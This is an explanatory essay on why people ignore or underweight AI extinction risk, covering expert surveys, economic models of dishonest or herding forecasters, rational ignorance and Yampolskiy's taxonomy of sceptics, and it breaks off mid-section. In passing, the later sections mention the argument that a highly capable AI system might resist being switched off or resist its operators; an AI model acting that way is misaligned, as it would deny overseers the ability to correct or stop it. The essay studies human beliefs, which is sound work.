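# Why some people ignore AI risk: the dishonest-forecast and ignorance explanations

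## The puzzle and the explanations offered for it

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Researchers have polled experts about it since 2012. In the 2023 round of a recurring survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Several writers have remarked that people who give such numbers rarely talk or plan as if they believed them, and that the wider world pays even less attention. Müller and Bostrom noted in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that some people expected superintelligent machines within a few decades, while among others the whole subject was "ignored or considered science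 fiction".

Underweighting AI here means giving it less attention or probability than one's own stated forecasts imply, or than later events justified. Someone can underweight AI in this sense even if a catastrophe is unlikely.

Two common explanations for why some people ignore AI risk are that their stated forecasts are dishonest, distorted by reputation, funding or group loyalty, and that they do not know the technology or the arguments. Alternatively, sceptics may know the arguments and sincerely reject them, and many people may have no settled belief to report.

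### Three statements of the puzzle

The blogger Scott Alexander gave an early version in *SSC Journal Club* (2017), a post about a survey that had just appeared. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, had contacted 1,634 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Alexander put three of their results side by side:

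- He took the timing answers to mean that half of the experts saw at least a 10% chance, within ten years, of high-level machine intelligence (unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers).
- About 40% thought that the argument for an "intelligence explosion", a rapid jump from that level to something vastly more capable, was more likely right than wrong.
- 70% agreed that an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, about why highly advanced AI might pose a risk, pointed at a problem of at least moderate importance.

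If the three opinions are independent, 14% of experts (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7) hold all of them. Yet only 5% said Russell's problem was among the most important in the field, and only 1.4% thought working on it now was much more valuable than working on other problems.

The 14% is uncertain, as Alexander acknowledged, because he had no individual answers and assumed independence. The timing figure is also doubtful. It comes from an average of everyone's probability curves, so a minority with very short forecasts could produce it even if well under half of the respondents gave 10%. The explosion figure depends on wording. When Grace and colleagues described the event itself (AI vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of high-level machine intelligence), the median probability was 10%. Alexander noticed the mismatch but could only guess at its cause.

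Some of the gap remains even without any multiplication. Of the respondents, 39% called Russell's problem important or among the most important, but 63% thought work on it was less valuable at that time than work on other problems, and 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on minimizing AI's risks. Alexander's more generous interpretation was that researchers thought the problem was real but that it was too early to work on it. He also offered a less generous one, comparing them to people who agree that the poor need necessities more than they themselves need luxuries, and that their money could pay for those necessities, but who balk at the conclusion because acting on it would be a lot of work and would look weird.

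In a 2023 post, *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compared survey answers with public tone. In a 2022 survey, 48% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Bensinger thought the level of seriousness he saw among machine-learning researchers on social media and in mainstream venues was "wildly out of step" with that result. Readers objected that only 17% of the researchers contacted had replied, and that worried people may be more likely to reply, and Bensinger reworded the sentence to describe the survey rather than the field. His claim about public tone has weaker support, because it rests on his impression of how researchers talk rather than on a count.

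Bensinger offered four partial causes. First, researchers confuse a conservative prediction with a conservative decision. He borrowed an illustration from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky: someone cautiously forecasting a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic. Likewise, a researcher who predicts modest effects from AI may feel careful without planning for large ones the way the engineer does. Second, researchers wait for an unmistakable signal that alarm is socially acceptable. Third, they treat future AI as more of what they already know. Fourth, they think about extinction in the detached way people think about myths. None of these causes requires anyone to lie. Bensinger also thought that few researchers had a confident case for safety, and that the most common attitude was "I haven't thought about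 it much" or a moderate worry that they didn't act on.

A computer science student raised the puzzle about other fields in *Why does AGI occur almost nowhere, not even just as a remark*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where AI risk is a frequent subject. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The student found almost no mention of it in the forecasts and goals that economists and political scientists publish for 2050 or 2070. The student argued that even a 20% chance of AGI within three decades should make it the first thing anyone discusses in a forecast of that length.

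The student proposed three explanations and doubted each. The first was that people in those disciplines are unaware of AI developments, but if the arguments were any good, the first economists to take them up should have made them mainstream. The second was that forecasters set AGI aside because no plan would survive it, but then they would sometimes say so in a side note. The third was that the discussion exists and the student had missed it, which the student found hard to believe after taking courses and reading in the field.

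The objection to the ignorance explanation is the weakest of these because it assumes that good arguments spread fast. Some people who replied to *Why does AGI occur almost nowhere* made this point, saying that few economists work on AI, journals prefer established topics, and experts may dismiss AGI as hype without examining the technical arguments. Another person defended the neglect by saying that economists don't build every forecast around fusion power either, because it doesn't exist yet. Someone else suspected self-interest, because established elites would lose importance if AGI mattered.

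### The candidate explanations

An insincere forecast differs from what the forecaster believes, whether through lying, shading the truth or staying silent. The forecaster can *understate* AI's impact, making it look smaller or later than they believe it will be, or *overstate* it, making it look larger or sooner. Either can be signalling, which means saying something because of what it shows about the speaker, such as seriousness or loyalty, rather than because it is true.

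Both kinds of dishonest forecast require that the speaker privately believes a different number from the one they give. Someone who has come to believe what is comfortable or profitable is sincere, and has a *motivated belief*. A sceptic uses this distinction in *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, granting that the prominent researchers who warn of extinction mean what they say, but attributing their belief to a general foreboding about the future and to motivated reasoning.

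*Ignorance* can mean three things. People may not know what AI systems can do. They may use the systems every day but never have met the arguments that more capable ones would be dangerous. Or they may know both but never have worked out what would follow for growth, pensions or war. Economists are the usual example of the last kind. In the discussion under *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, the post's writer objected to economists who have never considered AGI as a possibility, not to those who do not expect it within some period. Sceptics also accuse believers of ignorance. According to *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, many people who are confident of AGI in the very near term do not know that most experts disagree with them.

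*Informed disagreement* means knowing the evidence and arguments and sincerely judging the risk small or distant. The economist Robin Hanson comes close to a pure case. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that AI will certainly deserve a fair bit of effort at some point, but that "probably now isn't the right time", when nobody has concrete examples to work from. Informed disagreement is easy to confuse with the view that one may ignore the risk even though it is not negligible. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, written by a philosopher, complains that colleagues who dismiss AI risk seldom make clear whether they hold this view or think the risk negligible. Someone who holds it can sincerely put the risk at 10% and do nothing, and to others will look just like someone who overstates their estimate.

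Last, a number may be an *unconsidered answer*, which a respondent gave because a survey asked for one. Grace and colleagues found a strong hint of this. They asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines could do so in every occupation. The two questions are nearly the same, but the forecast for a 50% chance was 45 years away for the first and 122 years away for the second. A third of the respondents said that they had thought little or very little about when such machines would arrive. Ananya Karanam of University College London, who helped sort the concerns stated by nearly 4,000 AI researchers, found that most of them were concerned with everyday problems in how people use AI, not with apocalyptic scenarios. This fits a considered answer of 5%, since people can hold a belief without dwelling on it, but it is also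 what one would expect if respondents came up with the 5% when they were asked.

### Two routes from dishonesty to neglect

Worried people may hide their worry. One of Bensinger's readers worked through the incentives of a person who sincerely believes there is a 10% chance that AI destroys everything of value. If the person sounds the alarm and disaster comes, being right scores only, say, +1, because everyone is dead. If disaster has not come after five years, the person looks wrong and scores −5. The attention gained and the reputation for craziness cancel out, so the expected value of sounding the alarm is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.4. Staying calm scores only −1 if disaster comes, again because everyone is dead, and +1 for seeming sound if it does not. Its expected value is +0.8, so the person stays calm.

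The calculation changes if the speaker expects to be heard. Suppose that humanity has a 10% chance of being doomed without a serious response, that alarm raises the chance of such a response from 2% to 2.5%, and that the response would avert doom one time in five. Speaking up then adds 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.2, or 0.01 percentage points, to humanity's chance of survival. For anyone who cares about that survival at all, the gain far outweighs a little embarrassment. The reader invented the figures, but they show that the choice depends on whether people think their own words have any effect.

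If enough worried people choose to appear calm, each of them sees calm colleagues and concludes that few others are worried. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view and each wrongly thinks that few others do. Officials and journalists see the same calm and draw the same conclusion. The risk is then neglected by the worried people's own standards, because their private beliefs would support more action than anyone takes.

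Overstating leads to neglect differently. A founder who predicts AGI within five years only to impress investors, without believing it, will go on saving for retirement. Listeners notice and learn to discount such forecasts, including sincere ones. The founder's behaviour fits his or her real belief, so the forecast needs correcting, not the behaviour.

Bensinger described people giving high numbers on a survey but appearing calm in public, which looks more like understating the risk in public than overstating it on the survey. Grace and colleagues made their survey confidential and paid people for completing it, whatever their answers, so respondents had little to gain by inflating their numbers. Someone might still do so to make the field's average look alarming or to make AI look important.

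### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Answers are anonymous | Accuracy earns money | People learn more | Action costs money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understating | Forecasts rise above public statements | Forecasts rise | Facts about AI change little; news that colleagues worry too makes people speak up | People quietly spend more on precautions than their public words suggest |
| Overstating | Forecasts fall below public statements | Forecasts fall | Little change, since speakers already hold another view | People will not pay for what their forecasts imply |
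| Ignorance | No change | Little change, unless the reward is worth some study | Forecasts or concern shift, and the shift lasts | Spending follows the uninformed view and changes after learning |
| Informed disagreement | No change | No change | Little change, since the material is familiar | Spending is low and matches the low forecast |
| Unconsidered answers | No steady direction | Numbers move as people think for the first time, or people decline to answer | Answers swing with wording and the latest thing read, then drift back | Spending bears no relation to the number |

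No single column of the table separates all five explanations. For example, people who overstate their forecasts and people who give unconsidered answers both don't put money behind what they say, so asking them anonymously is a better way to tell them apart. A motivated belief should persist when people answer anonymously, because they aren't hiding anything, but it may weaken when a mistake becomes expensive.

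Some of these tests are also hard to run. Payment for accuracy needs a proper scoring rule, which pays best on average when forecasters report their true probability. It also needs a question that resolves while there is still someone to pay, which extinction rules out. Costly action is ambiguous because people may build AI while sincerely believing it is dangerous. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses why anyone would build a machine that they expect to kill them. It suggests there may be a grain of truth in one explanation, that builders assume someone else will do it anyway and that they might as well get rich first. One population can also contain all five types at once, and an average would hide them.

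### Why the cause of a belief does not settle its truth

It is easy to attribute forecasts about AI risk to motive, because people have incentives both to overstate the risk and to understate it. AI companies gain if the public thinks their products are safe, and also if investors think those products will change the world. Researchers who study catastrophic risk have careers that depend on the risk being large. A critic can explain away nearly any forecast by choosing the right incentive, without learning anything about AI.

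A forecaster's motives do matter when the forecast itself was the evidence. Suppose a listener starts at a 10% chance of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9, and then hears a researcher raise the alarm. If researchers are three times as likely to do that when the danger is real as when it isn't, the odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. If the listener then learns that this researcher would have raised the alarm either way, because a grant depended on it, the alarm carries no information and the estimate should return to 10%, not fall to zero. Likewise, a listener who learns that an executive's job is to reassure should return to the estimate they held before the executive spoke.

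A speaker's motives matter less for an argument than for testimony, because a listener can check the argument's steps without trusting the speaker. If Russell's argument is flawed, it is flawed whether or not the person repeating it is seeking a grant.

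## Why a forecaster might not say what they believe

Most research on insincere forecasts is about people who predict economic growth, interest rates or company profits, because researchers can compare those predictions with the outcome within a year or so. Similar incentives may affect people who forecast the effects of AI, but the outcome of those forecasts may be decades away.

### Shading a number

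The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q. The expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when q = p, so an honest report has the lowest expected penalty.

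Now suppose that colleagues think less of the forecaster the higher the reported probability q is. This adds a penalty of λq, where λ measures how much the colleagues mind. The forecaster minimizes (q − p)² + λq by reporting q = p − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, someone who privately believes 20% reports 10%.

A question that resolves in 2060 probably matters less to a forecaster's career than one that resolves next year. If the delay halves the weight of accuracy, the forecaster minimises ½(q − p)² + λq, where p is their private estimate, q is the estimate they report, and λ sets the penalty for reporting a higher risk. The best report is then p − λ, or zero if λ is larger than p. With λ = 0.2, everyone with a private estimate of 20% or less reports zero, so a listener can't tell someone who believes 1% from someone who believes 20%. A listener who knew λ could correct any report above zero, but λ differs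 from person to person and is hard to observe.

The problem is worse for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecast if it happened. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports q then has an expected penalty of only (1 − p)q², which is smallest at q = 0 whatever the value of p. Even without social pressure, a forecaster who cared only about the Brier score would report zero. People who give higher numbers must have some other reason, such as honesty.

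λ can also have the opposite sign. If an audience rewards dramatic numbers as strongly as the colleagues punished them, the forecaster who believes 20% reports 30% when accuracy has its full weight.

### Jobs that reward something other than accuracy

Robin Hanson has argued that accuracy matters little in many jobs that produce forecasts. In *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?*, an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, he described trying to sell companies internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on things such as sales and completion dates. The companies usually accepted that the markets were cheap and more accurate than their existing forecasts, but weren't interested.

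Hanson argues that forecasting is a small part of what pundits, academics and managers do for their audiences. Readers quote pundits to seem well informed, or to associate themselves with someone impressive who has a clear philosophical position. Academics advance by showing mastery of difficult methods, so they get more credit for a forecast's technique than for its accuracy. Managers have to hold together a coalition behind a project, and an honest estimate that it will probably fail could break up the coalition. They may also prefer to have no record that respected people doubted the project.

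His evidence is mostly anecdotal, and a company might turn down a prediction market for other reasons, such as the trouble of running it. But if he is right, forecasters shade their reports more than in the Brier example. With a weight w on accuracy, the best report is p − λ/(2w), so even mild disapproval can distort a forecast heavily when w is small. His argument also suggests why an economist with no view to hide might leave AGI out of a forecast for 2060, since a guess about AGI gives the economist little chance to show skill with the tools of economics.

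Hanson's remedy was to change custom so that it would be shameful to disagree in public and then refuse to define the disagreement clearly and bet on it.

Prominent forecasters have another reason to avoid exact numbers. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run forecasting tournaments for decades, told a conference that high-status forecasters can at best tie and more often risk losing status (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). They can protect themselves with phrases like "a distinct possibility", which Tetlock said can mean anything from 20% to 80%.

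### Credit and blame for a warning

Many experts never state a probability in public and only choose whether to warn. Let p be the probability an expert privately assigns to the danger, B the credit for a correct warning, and C the blame for a false alarm. An expert who cares only about reputation warns if pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(B + C).

If the credit for a correct warning equals the blame for a false alarm, an expert will warn only if they put the chance of disaster above 50%. If the credit is only a quarter of the blame, the threshold rises to 80%, and an expert who thinks disaster more likely than not may stay quiet. An expert whose estimate is 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, would warn only if the credit were more than 19 times the blame. Experts with low estimates will therefore stay quiet under most plausible rewards, and it is hard to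 tell from their silence whether they privately put the chance at 0.1%, 5% or 40%.

Experts may also be blamed for failing to warn of a disaster. If that blame is M, the condition becomes p(B + M) > (1 − p)C. If B is a quarter of C and M equals C, the threshold falls from 80% to about 44%. M depends partly on what other people said beforehand. *Heads In The Sand*, a post on Hanson's blog, notes that managers of failed projects like to say that "no one could have foreseen that", an excuse that works badly when a credible public record shows that people did foresee it. So each expert risks less by staying quiet if the others do too.

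This kind of lopsided reward can make a well-informed person look foolish. Economists often test whether forecasters are rational by checking whether their errors tend to fall in one direction. But as *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* points out, those tests can barely distinguish an irrational forecaster from a rational one who minds errors in one direction more than in the other. Similarly, if forecasters repeatedly predicted that AI advances would come later than they did, it would be hard to tell whether they had misunderstood the technology or had feared looking gullible more than looking slow.

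### Staying close to the crowd

In the examples so far, the audience had fixed likes and dislikes. The audience in models of reputation is trying to judge who is competent, and that alone can keep a forecaster from saying what they believe.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers worried about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they privately know. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each has a private hint about whether the investment will pay off. Only able managers get informative hints, and no manager knows whether they are able. Employers later see both decisions and the result, and revise their opinion of each manager's ability.

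Scharfstein and Stein assumed that able managers tend to make the same mistakes because they see parts of the same evidence. Two managers who fail together may therefore both be able but unlucky, while a manager who fails alone looks incompetent. Moreno de Barreda (2011) calls the motive "share the blame" in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*.

In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) proved that the second manager will generally copy the first even when their hints are independent. The original result required shared mistakes only because Scharfstein and Stein had chosen a special starting belief about the investment.

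In a version with two AI experts, Anna and Ben, everyone starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that AI will transform the economy within twenty years. Each expert has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Anna's evidence points to no, and she says so, which lowers everyone's estimate to 22%. Ben's evidence points to yes, which brings his own estimate back up to 40%. Saying 40% would reveal that his evidence pointed to yes, and he thinks there is a 60% chance that this will turn out to be wrong and make him look less able. So he agrees with Anna and says 22%.

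Ben has understated his belief by almost half, although nobody disapproves of high numbers. An audience that understands his incentives will learn nothing from his forecast, because he would have agreed with Anna whatever his evidence showed. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that in a longer line of experts, this kind of copying is certain to start eventually.

People also copy each other for honest reasons. If several careful colleagues expect little from AI, a sensible person treats their opinions as evidence. Economists call this statistical herding. It can produce the same cluster of forecasts as reputational herding, so agreement among experts doesn't by itself show that any of them is hiding something. Private estimates are more informative, because Ben's would be 40%, while someone the crowd had persuaded would give the crowd's number even in private.

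In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the reputational theory in a laboratory. Evaluators judged how well informed reporters were by comparing the reports with the truth. As the theory predicts, reporters were more truthful when the answer was more uncertain at the outset. This suggests that AI experts would be more candid about an open question than about one their field regards as settled.

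### Standing out from the crowd

A forecaster who wants attention has the opposite problem, because the fortieth person to predict 2% growth is unlikely to get press coverage. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who all have the same information and beliefs. Their employers pay them partly for accuracy and partly for publicity, which is shared among those who predict the exact result.

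For a forecaster who predicts x, the expected pay, apart from a fixed amount, is

−s(μ − x)² + bP·f(x)/n(x).

Here μ is the average outcome that everyone expects, f(x) is the probability that x happens, and n(x) is the number of forecasters who predict x. P is the value of the publicity, while s and b measure how much the employer cares about accuracy and publicity. If only accuracy counts, everyone predicts μ. If only publicity counts, forecasters spread out until every prediction offers the same chance of a prize, which happens when n(x) is proportional to f(x). Suppose 100 such forecasters all believe there is a 10% chance of AGI arriving within five years. Ten of them will predict it and the other 90 will predict later dates, so they will seem to disagree even though they all believe the same thing.

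Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of annual US growth that 129 organisations gave to a newsletter between 1976 and 1995. They expected independent consultants, who need publicity most, to stray furthest from the average forecast, and industrial corporations, which use forecasts for their own planning, to stray least. The consultants' forecasts differed from the average by 0.82 percentage points, and the corporations' by 0.37.

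The difference is large and in the predicted direction, but the type of employer explained only a tenth of the variation in how far forecasts strayed. The consultants also made the largest errors, which could be because they were simply worse at forecasting or too confident in their own methods. The study did not include their private forecasts, which would have shown whether they published what they believed.

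In this model, only people who turn out to be right win the prize. Laster and colleagues also described a "Rolodex hypothesis", under which journalists call on people who are reliably optimistic or pessimistic to get a range of views, whether or not their predictions come true. This hypothesis fits AI better than the prize does, because a commentator who predicts AGI or doom decades ahead can get years of attention before anyone can check the prediction.

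Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) compared the two motives directly in *The strategy of professional forecasting*. They found that a forecaster whose audience expects honesty, and judges how well informed the forecaster is, will shade towards what people believed beforehand. For example, suppose people have long expected some AI milestone in 50 years, but a forecaster's private evidence alone points to 10. Giving equal weight to both produces an honest forecast of 30. If the forecaster said 30, the audience would work out that the private evidence pointed to 10. The forecaster thinks the truth is nearer 30, so evidence that pointed to 10 will probably look poor in the end. Evidence that pointed to 30 would look better, and someone who had it would honestly forecast 40, so the forecaster says 40.

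Shading a forecast no longer works when the audience recognizes it. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that forecasts then become imprecise instead of slanted, much like Tetlock's "distinct possibility". But in a winner-take-all contest, forecasters exaggerate their differences.

Strategy may not fully explain even professional forecasters' predictions. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* shows that individuals change their economic forecasts too much in response to news, possibly because they want to stand out. But people who don't call themselves professional forecasters do the same, and they presumably have less reputation to protect.

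### Looking like the wrong sort of person

An expert may worry more about seeming biased than about seeming incompetent. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, modelled an adviser who wants the same thing as the decision-maker. The decision-maker can't tell her apart from a biased adviser, who recommends the same course whatever the evidence. After acting on the advice, the decision-maker learns the truth, revises his opinion of the adviser and then consults her again on something else.

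Suppose that the question is whether an AI system is dangerous, with even odds at the start. Half of all advisers are honest, with evidence that is right 80% of the time, and half are alarmists who always warn. If the honest ones say what they believe, their reputations change as follows:

- An adviser who gives reassurance must be honest, because alarmists never do.
- An adviser whose warning proves false has only a 17% chance of being honest.
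- An adviser whose warning proves correct has a 44% chance of being honest, down from 50%.

Even a correct warning damages the adviser's reputation, because alarmists give correct warnings more often than honest advisers do. An honest adviser who wants to influence later decisions may therefore reassure when she ought to warn. She can do this purely for the public good, for example to save her credibility for a decision she thinks matters more. Morris showed that if honest advisers care enough about their reputations, the advice carries no information.

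Morris built on the economist Glenn Loury's argument that people who share a community's values usually also want to keep its approval, so they avoid saying things that offend it. Those who speak anyway are then more likely to be outsiders, which gives listeners more reason to be suspicious and makes speaking even worse for a person's reputation. If moderate researchers stop discussing extinction because it sounds eccentric, a larger share of those who still discuss it will be eccentric.

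The economist Timur Kuran described a broader kind of silence in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He called it preference falsification, misrepresenting what one wants or thinks because of perceived social pressure. In his account, the pressure comes from the public at large and weakens as more people speak out.

A small change in one person's willingness to speak can then greatly change how many others do. In a group of ten worried researchers, one might speak regardless, another once one person has spoken, a third once two have, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the second researcher needs two people to have spoken instead of one, only the first ever speaks, although the group's private beliefs are the same. Kuran used this mechanism to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who take part in them. Public alarm about AI could likewise rise suddenly without many people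 changing their minds. While the silence lasts, it can also produce pluralistic ignorance.

### Which way the incentives push

None of these incentives always favours calm or always favours alarm. The direction depends on the audience and on what it has already heard.

| Incentive | Towards understating | Towards overstating |
|---|---|---|
| Social cost of a number | Colleagues find talk of catastrophe embarrassing | Colleagues find caution complacent or unambitious |
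| Credit and blame | A false alarm costs more than a missed danger | A missed danger costs more than a false alarm |
| Seeming competent | Respected people have predicted small effects | Respected people have predicted rapid change |
| Winning attention | Most others predict dramatic change | Most others predict small effects |
| Not seeming biased | Listeners are on guard against alarmists | Listeners are on guard against industry apologists |

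Wanting attention and wanting to seem competent push a forecaster in opposite directions with the same audience. Concern for reputation can also lead unbiased experts to take the unpopular position deliberately, under conditions that Chen and Ishida (2014) identified in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*.

A critic who uses one of these models should therefore identify the forecaster's audience before looking at the forecast. An economist in a department where nobody mentions AGI has mostly incentives to understate, while a founder talking to investors who expect a revolution has reasons to overstate. If dishonesty helps explain why people ignore AI risk, it probably does so mainly through people in the economist's position, because there are far more of them and they say so little in public that their insincerity would be hard to notice.

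### Lying, silence and motivated belief

A forecaster who believes the risk is 20% but says 5% is lying, or at least shading the truth. If they change the subject instead, they have said nothing false and may feel no guilt. Silence is also easier to defend later, since they can say that nobody asked. Either way, the forecaster still knows the estimate they are hiding.

People with a motivated belief, one they hold because it is comfortable, are not hiding a different forecast. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole argued in *Mindful Economics* (2016) that people protect such beliefs by avoiding unwelcome information, explaining it away or forgetting it.

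An engineer who enjoys her work at an AI company and owns shares in it might put off reading about the dangers of AI, look harder for flaws in the alarming papers than in the reassuring ones, and remember the flaws better than the arguments. After two years, she might sincerely put the risk at 1%. If she also can't explain the main arguments for a higher number, a test of her knowledge would correctly classify her as ignorant, but it wouldn't show why she doesn't know them.

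Economists have had the same difficulty in simpler settings. Laster and colleagues cite a study by Takatoshi Ito, who found that exchange-rate forecasts leaned towards outcomes that would benefit the forecaster's employer. He called these "wishful expectations" and left open whether the forecasters were fooling themselves or deliberately serving their employers. Laster and colleagues didn't find this bias in the growth forecasts they studied, but they acknowledged that their categories didn't separate firms that gain a lot from growth from those that gain little.

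One way to separate motivated belief from ignorance is to give people new information. An uninformed person with nothing at stake should respond equally to good and bad news, while someone protecting a belief should accept welcome news more readily. Raising the penalty for being wrong separates the two less well, because it may also change an uninformed person's mind by making study worthwhile. Comparing people with different interests doesn't separate them well either, because an engineer at an AI company differs from an outsider in what she knows as well as in what she stands to gain.

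The distinction matters for anyone who hopes to change minds by explaining AI risk. Bénabou and Tirole noted that well-educated and analytically skilled people are often no less prone to motivated reasoning, because they are better at finding reasons to believe what suits them. An explanation that would inform someone new to the arguments may only give the engineer more to find fault with.

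## How people can stay ignorant of AI risk

An engineer with shares in an AI company has a reason to avoid learning about the dangers of AI. Most people have no such stake, but they can stay uninformed because learning takes time and seems to make no difference, or because the people around them look calm.

### When learning isn't worth the trouble

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that voters have little reason to study policy. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who spends weeks on monetary policy does all the work of learning and gets almost none of the benefit. This is called rational ignorance, which means staying uninformed because the effort of learning outweighs what one person can gain from it.

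The same reasoning applies to AI risk. Suppose Maria would need 20 hours to understand the subject and values her time at $30 an hour, so learning about it would cost her $600. Suppose also that there is a one in four chance that what she learns changes how she votes, donates or works. If it does, her action has a one in ten million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have killed everyone.

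If Maria cares only about herself and values her survival at $10 million, the expected benefit of learning is

1/4 × 1/10,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $0.25.

She would spend $600 to gain 25 cents. But learning would also save an average of 200 lives among the other 8 billion people (1/4 × 1/10,000,000 × 8 billion), at a cost of $3 each. Anyone who would give up more than $3 to save a stranger should do the reading.

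So at these odds, rational ignorance explains only the behaviour of very selfish people. It explains more if one person's influence is much smaller. If the chance of making a difference is one in a hundred billion, learning about AI risk costs $30,000 for each life saved, and a generous person might reasonably spend the time on something else. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

Maria also can't do this calculation until she has learned something about AI risk. If all she has heard is that it is science fiction, she will put her chance of preventing a catastrophe at zero and stop there. People can therefore stay ignorant of a subject they would think worth studying if they knew what was at stake.

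Some knowledge of AI is useful to the person who has it. A translator deciding whether to retrain benefits from knowing what AI systems can do, but gains almost nothing from knowing why a more capable system might resist being switched off. Rational ignorance therefore predicts that many people will know AI products fairly well but hardly know the arguments about catastrophe. It is a weaker explanation of ignorance among economists who forecast the next 50 years, because reading about AGI is close to their job. But if Hanson is right that such jobs don't reward accuracy, these economists would have little reason to read about it.

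### Cheap beliefs

Many uninformed people have strong opinions, although Downs's account suggests they should have weak ones. The economist Bryan Caplan offered an explanation in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). He argued that people can believe whatever feels best when a false belief does them almost no harm, and he called this rational irrationality.

If Maria is selfish, a false belief about AI risk costs her about 25 cents. If dismissing the risk gives her a dollar's worth of peace of mind or approval from her friends, she gains by dismissing it. She can form this motivated belief without calculating any of this. Unlike a driver who misjudges a bend and finds out at once, she never experiences anything that would correct her mistake.

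People can have a lot of influence over AI risk and still have little selfish reason to care about it. If an engineer's work raises the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, the expected cost to the engineer is only $100, using the same $10 million value for a life, while the expected number of deaths among everyone else is 80,000. For the head of a leading AI company, whose decisions might raise the risk by a full percentage point, the personal cost is $100,000. A selfish executive might accept that in return for a fortune, but a loss that large easily justifies 20 hours of reading about the risk. Rational ignorance therefore can't explain why the most powerful people would be uninformed, although selfishness could explain why they take a risk they understand.

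Both theories can explain alarm about AI as well as calm. A person with no influence loses as little by believing that doom is certain as by believing that all is well, and may enjoy the sense of living at a momentous time or the company of others who believe the same. Someone who picks up an alarming estimate from a headline and never checks it is as rationally ignorant as someone who does this with a reassuring one.

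### Experts in the wrong subject

AI researchers have already done much of the necessary learning, so the effort it takes is a weaker explanation in their case. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that they can still be ignorant of AI risk, because knowing how to build AI doesn't mean knowing how to make it safe. He compared them to an expert on cement, who doesn't necessarily know where to put a building's emergency exits. Most AI researchers specialise in a single branch, such as computer vision, and may never have studied safety. The public may still treat their opinions as expert opinions on AI risk.

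Yampolskiy sorted sceptics into six types:

- non-experts, such as psychologists and web developers who comment on AI safety without training in it
- "wrong experts", who know AI but not AI safety
- professional sceptics, who belong to organisations that question unusual claims
- people who don't know the literature on AI risk
- people who have met only weak arguments for the risk, or have misunderstood the strong ones
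- people with a conflict of interest or a psychological bias.

Four of the six items on Yampolskiy's list are forms of ignorance. None describes a critic who has read the best arguments, understood them and still thinks they are wrong, so we can't tell from the list whether ignorance is more common than informed disagreement. Though Yampolskiy acknowledged elsewhere in the paper that some scepticism is a sincere search for truth, he didn't count how many critics had read the literature, and wrote only that many "seem to be completely unaware" of it.

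The comparison with cement is only partly convincing. People who build AI have relevant knowledge about how quickly it might improve and whether current methods could reach human-level ability, though they may know less about whether a very capable system would resist its operators. Many real fires have tested the advice of experts on emergency exits, but Yampolskiy himself noted that superintelligent systems don't exist yet and nobody can test their safety. A safety researcher's authority on that subject depends mostly on arguments, which outsiders can examine too.

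People who overrate the risk can also be experts in the wrong subject. Yampolskiy remarked that anyone who has seen *Terminator* feels qualified to join the debate "on either side". His list of sceptics' objections includes the complaint that safety researchers don't write code. A safety researcher who predicts economic collapse without knowing any economics makes the same mistake as a computer-vision researcher who dismisses extinction risk without reading about it.

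It is also hard to identify the right experts. People who find the arguments for AI risk weak are unlikely to spend their careers studying them, so agreement among safety researchers partly reflects who chose to enter the field.

### How arguments lose their audience

The same selection can happen among people who only read about AI risk. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey of sceptical arguments, describes the process and credits the idea to the economist Philip Trammell's 2019 blog post, *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* A forum post with the same title quotes his reasoning.

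Trammell imagined people deciding whether to look into an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money or that Sikhism is true. Each person hears a first round of arguments and judges how compelling they are, with some random error. Those who find the arguments too weak leave. The others raise their remaining objections and hear a second round in reply, and so on. Only people who found the earlier arguments persuasive hear the later ones.

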